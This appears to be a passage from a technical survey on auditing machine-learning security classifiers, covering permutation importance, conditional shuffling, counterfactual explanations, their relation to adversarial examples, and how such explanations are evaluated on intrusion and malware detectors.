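Permutation importance should be measured on data the model has not trained on. If a classifier has memorised an accidental feature, shuffling that feature will worsen its results on the training data even when the feature is useless on new files. Breiman's version scored each tree only on examples that the tree had not trained on. For network data, testing on new examples means holding out whole attack campaigns, as Campos did.

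Averaging over repeated shuffles reduces only the variation caused by shuffling. The scores also depend on which inputs are in the test set, and the auditor can estimate this variation by resampling the test inputs with replacement and recomputing the scores. Retraining the classifier is a third source of variation, because it would produce a different model with its own scores.

### Useful features and used features

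The three-feature detector from earlier, z = 6e + 2s + 3t − 6, illustrates what permutation importance measures. Suppose half of a large test set are malicious files identical to File A (entropy 0.9, suspicious imports 0.5, build-tool marker on) and half are typical benign files (0.6, 0.1, marker off). The detector classifies them all correctly. The table gives the rise in its error rate when each feature is shuffled, and the change in log loss, which is higher when the detector gives the correct label a lower probability.

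| Shuffled feature | Rise in error rate | Rise in log loss | Model reliance (log loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| Suspicious imports | 0 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| Build-tool marker | 25 percentage points | 0.39 | 6.6 |

Shuffling the marker switches it on in half of the benign files, and the detector flags all of those. Shuffling entropy or imports makes the detector less confident but changes no decision. The gradient for File A put entropy first because the detector is most sensitive to it per unit. Permutation importance puts the marker first because entropy differs by only 0.3 between the two kinds of file, while the marker changes from 0 to 1.

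Suppose the same detector runs at a company where the build tool is unrelated to malice, and half of the benign files and half of the malicious files carry the marker. The detector flags the marked benign files, so its error rate is 25%. After the marker is shuffled, about half of the benign files still carry it, and the error rate stays at 25%. The marker's importance is therefore zero, even though it causes every false alarm.

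The score thus measures how much a feature helps the classifier on a particular dataset. A feature can score zero even though the classifier uses it, if using it doesn't help. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that compares the outputs before and after the shuffle with each other instead of with the correct labels. At the second company, this variant would show that shuffling the marker changes a quarter of all decisions. It also needs no labels, so an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses a feature should compute it alongside the standard score.

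A global importance score also hides where a feature matters, because quite different local patterns can have the same average. Wang and colleagues show this with a model of bicycle rentals, in which the importance of temperature changes considerably over the day. An auditor can recover some of the detail by computing separate scores for each attack type or customer.

### Three copies of one feature

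Suppose a dataset contains three yes-or-no features that are all 1 for malicious inputs and all 0 for benign ones. Half of the inputs are malicious. The classifier takes a majority vote of the three features and is always right.

Shuffling the first feature gives some inputs the wrong value, but the other two features still form a correct majority. The classifier makes no errors, so the first feature scores 0, as do the second and third when each is shuffled alone. If the auditor shuffles all three columns together, so that each input receives all three values from another input, half of the decisions are wrong. An auditor who looked only at the individual scores would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on none of the features.

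Shuffling one feature at a time also creates inputs such as (1, 0, 0), which never occur in the data, and the scores of zero depend entirely on how the classifier treats them. A second classifier that looks only at the first feature would agree with the majority vote on every real input, but its scores would be 50%, 0 and 0. Ordinary test data would never reveal this difference, but it could matter to an attacker who can change the first feature alone.

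Security datasets contain many features that nearly duplicate each other, such as overlapping statistics in a flow record or header fields that record the same compiler. If a shortcut appears in two such features, both could have permutation importance scores close to zero.

### Ten attacks in ten thousand flows

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 flows in a test set are attacks, and the classifier uses a single yes-or-no feature that identifies them perfectly. Shuffling this feature randomly redistributes its 10 positive values among the 10,000 flows, so each attack has a 10/10,000 = 0.001 chance of receiving one. The expected recall, the share of attacks that the classifier detects, therefore falls from 1 to 0.001.

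The classifier now misses about 10 attacks and flags about 10 benign flows. These 20 or so errors in 10,000 decisions lower accuracy only from 100% to about 99.8%. The feature's importance of 0.2 percentage points looks negligible, although shuffling it has made the classifier useless. In a more complicated classifier, shuffling another feature might cause 100 false alarms and no missed attacks. That feature would rank well above this one, because accuracy would fall by a full percentage point.

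The auditor should choose a metric that suits the claim. If the audit is about catching attacks, the auditor should measure the fall in recall at the threshold the operator uses. If it is about the analysts' workload, the rise in the false-positive rate or the fall in precision (the share of alerts that are real) is more relevant. Recall shouldn't be reported alone, because a shuffle that made the classifier flag everything would raise recall to 1. With only ten attacks, recall on a single shuffle changes in steps of 0.1, and adding more shuffles doesn't make up for having so few attacks.

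Accuracy can be misleading when benign traffic is the rare class, as it is in some research datasets. Herzalla, Lunardi and Andreoni Lopez (2023), in *TII-SSRC-23 Dataset*, present 8.6 million flows, of which only about 1,300 are benign. A classifier that called every flow malicious would be more than 99.98% accurate. One of their classifiers was 99.84% accurate, but its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 57.87%.

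*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Subasi, Cree and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case, in which a neural network using three features had an accuracy of 0.998 but flagged 131 of the 635 benign flows in the test data. The paper recommends the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts of right and wrong decisions and equals 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The network's coefficient was 0.867. In the example with ten attacks, permuting the feature would lower the coefficient from 1 to about 0, so this metric would also reveal the feature's importance.

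### Shuffled inputs that could not exist

Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that impossible inputs are the main reason permutation importance misleads. If a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model assess pregnant men. In flow data, shuffling can likewise make the mean gap between packets larger than the maximum gap. The model's output on such inputs depends on how its learning method happens to extrapolate beyond the training distribution.

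Hooker and Mentch tested the argument on simulated data, where they knew each feature's true effect. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, feature 6 had no effect, and features 7 to 10 had weights from 0.5 to 1.5. Features 1 and 2 were either independent or correlated at 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 examples at a time.

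When the features were independent, all the models ranked them correctly. With correlated features, the forests and neural networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, although all five have the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly, because a linear model extends the same straight line into regions without data and its permutation importance depends only on each feature's weight and variance. The distortion therefore occurs only when a flexible model is used with correlated features, which is normal in security.

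A simpler simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome depended only on feature 1, and feature 2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with it. On a plot of the two features, the training data lay along a diagonal, but the shuffled points filled the whole square. In the corners with no training data, each tree of the forest based its prediction on training examples from one end of the diagonal or the other. Shuffling a point into one of these corners could therefore change its prediction a lot, so the irrelevant feature appeared important. Neural networks failed differently, because their predictions in the corners varied widely from one training run to the next.

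The score reflected how the forest responded to feature 2 in those corners, but it was misleading about how the forest behaves on real data. Whether this matters in an audit depends on whether an attacker can produce the unusual inputs. No attacker can send a connection whose mean gap exceeds its maximum gap, so the classifier's response to one is irrelevant. But an attacker may well be able to build a program with a combination of header fields that no ordinary compiler produces.

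### Keeping the shuffled inputs realistic

The simplest remedy is to shuffle related features as a block, so that the mean and the maximum always come from the same flow. The score then measures how much the classifier relies on the group, but not how that reliance is divided among its features. It also depends on which features are grouped. If a classifier took a majority vote of five identical features, shuffling any two as a block would leave its output unchanged, so the block would score 0. Shuffled values can also be inconsistent with features outside the block, for example if the packet sizes no longer match the total number of bytes.

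Conditional permutation instead replaces a feature's value with one that is plausible given the input's other features. One method predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found that this can still produce values outside the range of the data. Their method first converts each feature to a bell-shaped scale, shuffles the errors there, and converts the results back. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the dependence between features has a particular form, called a Gaussian copula. Security data may not meet this condition because they contain yes-or-no fields and follow rigid rules.

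Another option is to use knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that keep the correlations of the originals but carry no extra information about the label. Statisticians developed them to limit false discoveries when selecting features.

The remedies can change the results greatly. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to a standard dataset of Boston house prices. Plain shuffling gave the top feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, a score of about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so the shuffled model did much worse than always guessing the average price. The score fell to 0.72 with their conditional method but only to 54 with their version of knockoffs, a 75-fold difference between two methods meant to solve the same problem. A random forest on the same data was much less affected. A useful warning sign was the long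 tail of extreme predictions that appeared after plain shuffling. An auditor can check for the same sign by comparing a classifier's raw scores before and after shuffling.

Conditional scores, however, understate the importance of correlated features. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, knowing one leaves only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the other's variance unexplained. In a linear model, the conditional score is then 19% of what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99 it is 2%, even though the model's weights are the same. In the three-copy example, the other two copies determine each feature completely, so conditional shuffling changes nothing and every feature scores 0.

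Researchers disagree about whether a feature's importance score should fall when it is correlated with another feature. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation and treated the conditional values as correct. For features 1 and 2, these values fell from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rose to 0.9. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider understatement as worrying as extrapolation, partly because a correlation in the training data may not hold later. They propose changing a feature in small steps that stay close to real data and adding up the effects. Borgonovo and colleagues tried their own score based on similar steps and considered it a flaw that features 1 and 2 scored the same as features 3 to 5. By Zhu and Apley's standard, that result is correct because all five features have the same weight.

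Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, trace the disagreement to different goals. Conditional scores suit choosing which features to collect, because a feature that duplicates others is not worth collecting. They are less suited to finding which measurements carry the signal. Their own method converts the features into independent components, scores those and passes the scores back to the original features. It can therefore assign importance to a feature that merely correlates with a useful one, which would be a mistake in an audit of what a particular classifier computes. But a low conditional score does little to rule out a suspected shortcut, since another field may contain the same trace.

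Refitting avoids artificial inputs: the auditor removes the feature, trains a new classifier and compares its error with the original's. This shows whether the task can be done without the feature, but the deployed classifier may still rely heavily on a feature that a new one could do without. Refitting also requires the training data and a new model for each feature tested, which would mean thousands of models for *EMBER2024*.

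| Method | What the score measures | Result for three identical features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffle | Loss of performance when one feature carries another input's value | 0 for each |
| Block shuffle | Loss of performance when the whole group does | 50% for the group |
| Conditional shuffle or knockoff | Loss of what the other features cannot supply | 0 for each |
| Refitting without the feature | Loss of performance in a new classifier | 0 for each |

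Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, show that, for an ideal model and squared error, the importance score from conditional shuffling is twice the score from refitting without the feature. Without the feature, the best a model can do is predict the average of the full model's predictions over the feature's plausible values, which adds the variance of those predictions to the error. Conditional shuffling compares the predictions for two independent draws from the same plausible values, and their expected squared difference is twice that variance. Real models are not ideal, so the ratio can differ in practice.

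Reyero Lobo and colleagues also prove that, for an ideal model, plain permutation importance is zero exactly when a feature adds nothing to what the others already reveal about the label, a property called conditional independence. This counters the common view that plain permutation can detect only whether a feature is related to the label at all. An ideal model ignores a feature that adds nothing, so shuffling it has no effect. The proof assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, so it does not cover the three copies. A model trained on limited data may also still respond to useless features, as the forest did in the simulation.

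They also don't know of a fully valid significance test for plain permutation scores. The usual t-test produces too many false positives when features are strongly correlated. Ai and Niu (2026) show in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* that plain shuffling can support valid tests of conditional independence in large samples, if the analyst divides each test statistic by its own estimated standard error and meets further conditions. But these tests concern relationships in the data, so they don't establish whether a particular classifier relies on a feature.

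Conditional replacement can also explain a single alert. Wang and colleagues keep the rest of the input fixed, draw plausible values for one feature and measure how much the output changes. A score of zero has three possible causes: the classifier ignores the feature, the other features determine its value, or all of its plausible values lead to the same output. Only the first would support a claim that the alert did not depend on the feature.

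### One task, many rankings

Subasi and colleagues compared permutation importance with SHAP and with the importance measures built into some models, such as a linear model's weights. They used a decision tree, a linear classifier and a small neural network on two public datasets. One has 1.2 million flows from a 5G test network. The other, UDPLag, has 674,463 flows, of which only 4,016 are benign.

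On the 5G data, the results were fairly consistent. For the decision tree, all three methods ranked a sequence number and a time-to-live value (which can be a shortcut) as the top two features, regardless of the random seed. The sequence number was a top feature for every model. On UDPLag, the leading features changed with the method, the model and the seed.

The researchers then trained new decision trees on only the top three features from each ranking. They called a set of features transferable if the new tree reached a Matthews coefficient of at least 0.95. One of five sets met this threshold on the 5G data, and four of eleven did on UDPLag. In the 5G data, 15 of the 91 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some other feature, as did 30 of the 77 in UDPLag, and removing all of these features changed the rankings. Correlated features are a problem for SHAP too. Changing the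 neural network's training settings also altered its SHAP rankings, while its Matthews coefficient changed by no more than 2%.

Subasi and colleagues show that a feature ranking from one trained model is a poor guide to the next model, even if both come from the same data and perform equally well. An audit finding based on permutation importance should therefore lapse when the operator retrains the classifier. Their broader conclusion, that feature rankings have no tangible practical value for security experts, goes further than their evidence supports. A new seed produced a new model, and two models can solve the same task with different features, so two different rankings may both be correct. The transfer test measures whether three features are enough for a new tree, not whether the original model relied on them. Removing every strongly correlated feature, rather than keeping one from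 each group, also removes the information they share, so the rankings were bound to change.

Herzalla and colleagues ran permutation importance three times on each of three tree-based classifiers to account for variation in the scores. The scores of the leading features varied widely, but they pooled all the runs, so the spread combines differences between classifiers with random differences between shuffles. An auditor of a deployed classifier should keep the model fixed and report the variation between shuffles separately.

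Fisher and colleagues consider every model of a given type that performs nearly as well as a reference model, and report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among them. In the three-copy example, the error rate after shuffling the first feature would range from 0% for the majority vote to 50% for the classifier that uses only that feature. A high minimum would mean that every good model of that type relies heavily on the feature. They used this method to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, by examining models that approximate its scores. They concluded that race, sex and their potential stand-ins were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the approximating models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without access to COMPAS.

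## What does a counterfactual show about a decision, and could the changed input exist?

A counterfactual explanation, unlike permutation importance, concerns a single decision. For an alert, it usually gives the smallest change to the input that would have prevented the alert.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give such explanations a fixed form. The model returned score p because certain features had certain values. If those features had had other, stated values and everything else had stayed the same, it would have returned score p′. To find the changed input x′, they hold the trained model fixed and solve

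min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input, y′ is the desired score and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving away from the original. The software raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to y′. Because the search can settle on a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. Their search follows gradients, so it needs white-box access. Other programs try out many changes and query the model on each, which also works with black-box access and on decision trees.

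Anyone who can query the classifier can check that x′ changes the decision, however the software found it. This property is called validity, and attributions have no equally simple test. But the query doesn't show that x′ is the closest such input, and a more distant one may include changes that don't affect the decision. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a loan applicant who would wrongly conclude that gender mattered, because the explanation includes a change of gender that has no effect on the model. An auditor can check for such changes by undoing each one separately and running the classifier again.

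### Several correct answers for File A

The three-feature detector computes the score z = 6e + 2s + 3t − 6, where e is entropy, s is suspicious imports and t is the build-tool marker. File A has e = 0.9, s = 0.5 and t = 1, so it scores 3.4, well above the alert threshold of 0.

Lowering entropy alone cancels the alert only if entropy falls below 0.333, far below the typical benign value of 0.6. Removing the marker alone leaves z = 0.4, and cutting suspicious imports to zero alone leaves z = 2.4, so the detector still flags the file in both cases. Removing the marker cancels the alert if suspicious imports also fall below 0.3 or entropy also falls below 0.833.

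The distance measure determines which of these counterfactuals is closest to File A. If distance is the sum of the changes, lowering entropy by 0.567 is a smaller change than removing the marker and cutting imports, which add up to 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Euclidean distance favours several small changes over one large one, so the closest counterfactual under that measure lowers both entropy and imports.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), its typical distance from the median:

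d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A change then counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Suppose the MAD is 0.05 for entropy and 0.2 for imports. More than half of the files share the same marker value, so the marker's MAD is zero. The formula would divide by zero, so someone has to choose how much switching the marker counts. If it counts as 1, removing the marker and cutting imports comes to 2, while lowering entropy alone comes to 11.3.

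| Distance | Features allowed to change | e | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | all | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Euclidean | all | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Sum weighted by MAD | all | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sum weighted by MAD | e and s | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Any | e (not below 0.6) and s | no solution | | |

The values are limits that the file has to fall just below. All the answers are true, but only the third reveals the shortcut. An engineer might have a sensible reason to lock the marker, such as a customer who can't change build tools, but locking it removes the shortcut from the explanation. The last row shows that a failed search can be informative. With the marker on and entropy at 0.6 or more, z is at least 0.6 even without suspicious imports, so every such program triggers an alert.

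*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* calls the choice of distance a key challenge, because features are measured on scales that do not map onto one another. Wachter and colleagues show the problem in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They looked for the closest input that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, plain Euclidean distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Another student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. With the MAD-weighted distance, the first student's exam score fell to 34 and the grade average stayed the same.

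The search also set race to values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data recorded it as 0 or 1. The researchers fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer result. Yes-or-no security features need the same treatment. For example, an unrestricted Euclidean search on File A would set the build-tool marker to 0.79.

In the final results, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, while those for white students did not. Wachter and colleagues conclude that if a counterfactual changes a protected attribute, this is evidence that the decision depends on that attribute, but if it does not, this is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. The same applies to a suspected shortcut, as the first two rows of the table show.

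One remedy is to ask for several counterfactuals that change different features, a property called diversity. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) looks for sets of features whose change can alter the decision, where no smaller set within them can. File A has exactly two such sets: entropy alone, and imports together with the marker. Listing them would reveal the marker without anyone having to choose a distance. The list would omit the pair of entropy and the marker because changing entropy alone can alter the decision, even though removing the marker reduces the necessary drop in entropy from 0.567 to 0.067.

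Neither set supports a general rule. An entropy of 0.3 would cancel File A's alert, but a file with that entropy, the marker and only suspicious imports scores 0.8, and the detector flags it. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove that no method can always find new feature values that guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are. They also find that nearly all existing methods give answers that hold only if the rest of the input stays the same.

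### The same search can produce an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest such alteration "a counterfactual by a different name", and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating them coincide, and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

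*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples have different aims. Attackers often want a confident misclassification, and adversarial research rarely considers whether a person could act on the change. Freiesleben considers differences in aim too loose for a definition, since an attacker may want a realistic input and an engineer may study attacks to understand a model. Freiesleben instead defines adversarial examples by misclassification, so a perfect classifier would have none. It would still have counterfactuals, because some inputs would receive other decisions.

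An auditor of a security classifier can't tell from the feature values alone whether a counterfactual describes a harmless program or the original malware in a form that the detector now misses. For example, the detector passes an input with e = 0.9, s = 0.29 and t = 0, which could be either. A detailed counterfactual can therefore also help an attacker.

### Feature values that no file or connection has

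A simple search for a counterfactual changes each feature as if it were independent of the rest. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, point out that some combinations of features are meaningless in network data. For example, TCP flags are control bits that exist only in the TCP protocol, so a flow that uses another protocol, such as UDP, cannot have them. In their tests on network and phishing data, standard algorithms produced altered inputs, up to 82% of which broke rules of this kind.

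A combination of feature values may also be possible in general but unreachable from a particular input. A programmer can't directly set File A's entropy to 0.8. Unpacking the program might lower it to that value, but would also expose functions that the packing had hidden. If this raised the suspicious-import share to 0.7, the score without the marker would be 4.8 + 1.4 − 6 = 0.2. The detector would still flag the file, even though the marker was gone and entropy was below 0.833, the only changes specified in the counterfactual.

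Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, treat feasibility as a question of cause and effect. Their example is advice to get a master's degree without getting older. Other people of the same age may well have the degree, so the result looks normal in the data, but the person who receives the advice can't follow it. A counterfactual can therefore resemble real data and still be infeasible. They also distinguish global feasibility, which depends on rules that hold for everyone, from local feasibility, which depends on one user's circumstances. A contract that requires a particular build tool would be a local constraint.

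The simplest constraints lock features or limit their range. *GradCFA* (2026) lets the user list the features that may change and resets all the others to their original values. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) points out that range limits can't express relations between features. To keep a mean packet length from exceeding the maximum, for example, a search can add a penalty of max(0, mean − maximum) to its objective. Mahajan and colleagues use a similar penalty for a feature that can only increase. The penalty is zero if the feature rises, and it gets larger the further the feature falls.

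Software can also learn the rules from data. Sheatsley and colleagues start with every possible rule over the features and delete each one that some observed input breaks. If two yes-or-no features are always both on or both off, the surviving rules require them to be equal. This method needs no expert, but it can rule out inputs that are possible and just missing from the data. For example, if the training set had no benign files from the marked build tool, the software might treat such files as impossible. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest version of their method merely memorises the training data.

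Another approach rewards closeness to real examples. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, use the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a much higher one marks an outlier. Their search minimises the sum of

- the distance from the original input;
- penalties for breaking rules that experts have set;
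- penalties for breaking relationships inferred from the data;
- the number of changed features;
- the local outlier factor.

A sparse counterfactual, which changes few features, is easier to read. Sparsity can conflict with plausibility, because changing only one of several related features may produce an impossible input. The counterfactual returned therefore depends on how the search weights these two goals, as well as on how it measures distance.

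The most direct way to make sure that an input exists is to edit the real file and measure its features again. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), a study of hardening malware detectors, works out which feature changes correspond to edits that leave a program working. It rules out replacing the system functions a program calls, because doing so might break the program. Following advice to cut File A's suspicious imports may therefore mean writing a different program.

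### Does an audit need plausible counterfactuals?

Wachter and colleagues consider it at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that realism matters for modelling a disease but is not required for auditing a classifier. An audit should find faults such as a brain scan's result changing from healthy to diseased after a small alteration with no medical meaning.

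Their second objection is that realistic counterfactuals usually come from another trained model, a generator, which means explaining one black box with another. The auditor can't easily tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator. Their method uses no generator. To explain a healthy scan, it takes a similar scan that the classifier labels diseased, identifies the pixels responsible for that label, and moves a region of the healthy scan towards those pixels' values until the decision changes.

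With File A, a generator could hide a fault. In the training data, high entropy, suspicious imports and the build-tool marker tend to occur together. A generator trained on these data might reject a file with high entropy and no marker as unusual, and propose one like the typical benign file instead. The alert would disappear, but all three features would have changed, so the counterfactual would not single out the marker.

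The case for requiring counterfactuals to be plausible is that a classifier's behaviour on impossible inputs never affects a real alert. That behaviour may also be arbitrary, as it was for the neural networks in Hooker and Mentch's simulations. But plausibility is hard to define. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), some methods equate it with closeness to the original input and others with being representative of the domain.

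*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) proposes a different standard, faithfulness, which requires a counterfactual to be consistent with what the model has learned about the data. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains models so that their faithful counterfactuals are also plausible, instead of relying on the explanation method for plausibility. This is useful to an engineer before deployment. An auditor of an existing classifier can't retrain it, but can report implausible counterfactuals as a finding about the model.

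Much of this disagreement disappears once the audit claim is specific. An implausible counterfactual still correctly shows where the model's boundary lies, and it may be the quickest way to find a suspected shortcut. But it can't support advice to a programmer or a statement about how the classifier treats real traffic. An auditor should run the search with and without constraints and record which constraints applied. For example, if only the unconstrained search changes the marker, the constraints may have hidden a shortcut.

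### Eight methods on three intrusion datasets

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, compare eight ways of generating counterfactuals for flows that a neural network classifies as attacks. Two of the methods are their own and use diffusion, which adds noise to the attack record and then uses a trained model to remove it in small steps. At each step, a gradient pushes the record towards the benign class while a distance penalty keeps it near the original. The second method is a distilled version of the first, trained to do the same work in 250 steps instead of 2,500.

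The table gives results for 1,000 attack records per dataset, averaged over five runs. Each cell shows the share of attacks with at least one valid counterfactual, the average number of features changed, and the time taken to generate one explanation or, for some methods, a batch.

| Method | UNSW-NB15 (34 features) | CIC-DDoS-2019 (32 features) | CIC-IDS2017 (49 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 0%; 6.5; 0.04 s | 0%; 6.3; 0.01 s | 0%; 32.9; 0.01 s |
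| DiCE (random changes) | 99%; 33.2; 2.1 s | 4%; 3.8; 2.8 s | 100%; 3.6; 35.9 s |
| VCNet (generator trained with the classifier) | 97%; 34.0; under 0.001 s | 97%; 20.2; under 0.001 s | 93%; 30.0; under 0.001 s |
| SCD (earlier diffusion method) | 80%; 22.6; 3.0 s | 100%; 21.0; 8.1 s | 100%; 38.4; 3.7 s |
| New diffusion method | 100%; 19.5; 6.2 s | 100%; 22.6; 15.6 s | 100%; 34.1; 6.8 s |
| New method, distilled | 100%; 17.9; 0.9 s | 99%; 16.3; 1.7 s | 100%; 30.7; 0.5 s |

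Two further methods, FACE and CCHVAE, produced no valid counterfactuals on UNSW-NB15 and were too slow to test on the other datasets. FACE needed more than six minutes per explanation.

The distilled method is reliable and fast enough for an alert queue, but its explanations are far from minimal. On average it changed about half of the features in two datasets and 31 of 49 in the third, where DiCE changed fewer than four with the same validity. VCNet is the fastest by far, but it trains its own classifier alongside the generator, so it can't explain a detector that is already in use. The zeros for Wachter and colleagues' search are surprising, since the method raises λ to force a change of decision. They may reflect the software or its settings rather than the method.

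Galwaduge and Samarabandu measured plausibility with the local outlier factor, and the new methods scored well. But a good score doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual changes the decision or could exist. Of the five samples they print for one UDP attack, two don't change the decision. A third, which the classifier labels benign, has one forward packet, a maximum packet length of 0 and a total length of 77,926 bytes. Another that it labels benign has a single packet but six occurrences of a flag that a packet can carry only once. A simple arithmetic check would have rejected these last two.

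The researchers also turned counterfactuals into filtering rules. They left one type of attack out of the classifier's training data to imitate an unknown attack, generated counterfactuals for it, and trained a decision tree to separate the attacks from their benign counterfactuals. Each path through the tree to a mostly benign group became a rule. For a flood of traffic reflected off directory servers, one rule required acknowledgement flags, a short header and a protocol number between 3 and 11. The researchers consider these rules more informative than rules based on real benign traffic, which used more general features such as the mean gap between packets.

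According to the paper's abstract, the rules can filter out attacks effectively, but the study did not test this. The tree learned to separate attacks from generated inputs, some of which may be impossible, rather than from a network's real benign traffic. Both printed rules for the directory-server attack accept TCP (protocol 6) and exclude UDP (protocol 17), so a firewall that let through only matching traffic would block most ordinary domain-name lookups. An operator would need to measure both missed attacks and blocked benign flows before using such rules.

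### A language model proposes the change

In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify messages in Modbus, a protocol for controlling industrial equipment. They converted each message into a short string of tokens for its direction, function code, target unit, length, timing and any error. GPT-4o first labelled the message normal or critical, with an accuracy of about 98% on two datasets. In a second prompt, they asked it to copy the tokens that supported the label and propose one edit that would reverse the label, such as replacing function code 129 with 3.

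The researchers applied each edit and ran the same classifier again, and the label changed in only 23.43% of cases. Reporting the proposed edits without testing them would have been wrong about three times in four, even though the same language model had made the original decisions. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do better, but an auditor should still test every proposed edit.

The cited evidence did better, since removing all the cited tokens changed the label in 73.15% of cases and keeping only those tokens preserved it in 95.64%. However, removing tokens can leave a message without a function code, which is not valid Modbus, so part of the effect may come from the malformed message rather than from the loss of the evidence.

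If a proposed counterfactual fails to reverse the label, a different single-field edit might still do so. With so few fields, an auditor could try every permitted value of each one. At the reported maximum of $1.42 per thousand classifications, a few hundred queries would cost less than a dollar. That search would find every single-field edit that reverses the label or establish that none exists.

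### A changed verdict is not the cause of the attack

A valid counterfactual supports the causal claim that changing particular inputs changes the classifier's output. Wachter and colleagues stress that the claim requires no knowledge of cause and effect outside the model. File A would have passed without the marker and with fewer suspicious imports, but that doesn't mean the build tool made it malicious or that switching tools would make it safe.

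*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for networked medical devices, explains an alert about an attack that tricks time servers into flooding a victim with large replies. The alert disappears when four of the 61 features each fall by 4.2 to 4.8 standard deviations. This counterfactual shows one set of changes that reverses the classifier's decision, but another set might do so while leaving the flood just as strong. It therefore does not establish the study's conclusion that an attacker would have to reduce packet rate, duration and payload size so far that the attack lost its force. That conclusion may be true, but the evidence for it is knowledge of how such floods work.

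The study's second example is a ransomware alert that disappears when five of 16 features change. One of the changes turns a half-open connection into a completed one. According to the study, ransomware typically leaves connections half-open while it scans for targets. The classifier may well have learned that pattern, but a connection can also be left half-open because the server is down and doesn't answer.

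## How do explanation methods perform when tested on working detectors?

We can check an explanation of the three-feature detector against its formula, but a working detector has no known correct explanation to compare against, so researchers evaluate explanations indirectly. In the most common test, they delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the detector's score falls. If the decision depended on those features, the score should fall quickly.

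Warnecke and colleagues call this descriptive accuracy. For an input x that the detector assigns to class c, they set the k top-ranked features to zero and record the new score for that class:

DAₖ(x) = f_c(x with its k top-ranked features set to 0)

They increase k step by step, average the scores over many inputs and compute the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better because it means the score fell earlier.

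A companion test keeps the top features and deletes everything else. Sarpong and Commey give the usual names for the two measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only they remain. *PROVEX* (2025) applies both to an intrusion detector that examines a graph of activity on a computer. Removing the connections the explanation selected lowered the detector's probability by 0.82, and keeping only those connections lowered it by 0.15. Both are good scores, but removing any large part of the graph might also lower the probability. Repeating the test with an equal number of randomly chosen connections would show how much of the drop is due to which connections the explanation selected.

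### What to put in place of a deleted feature

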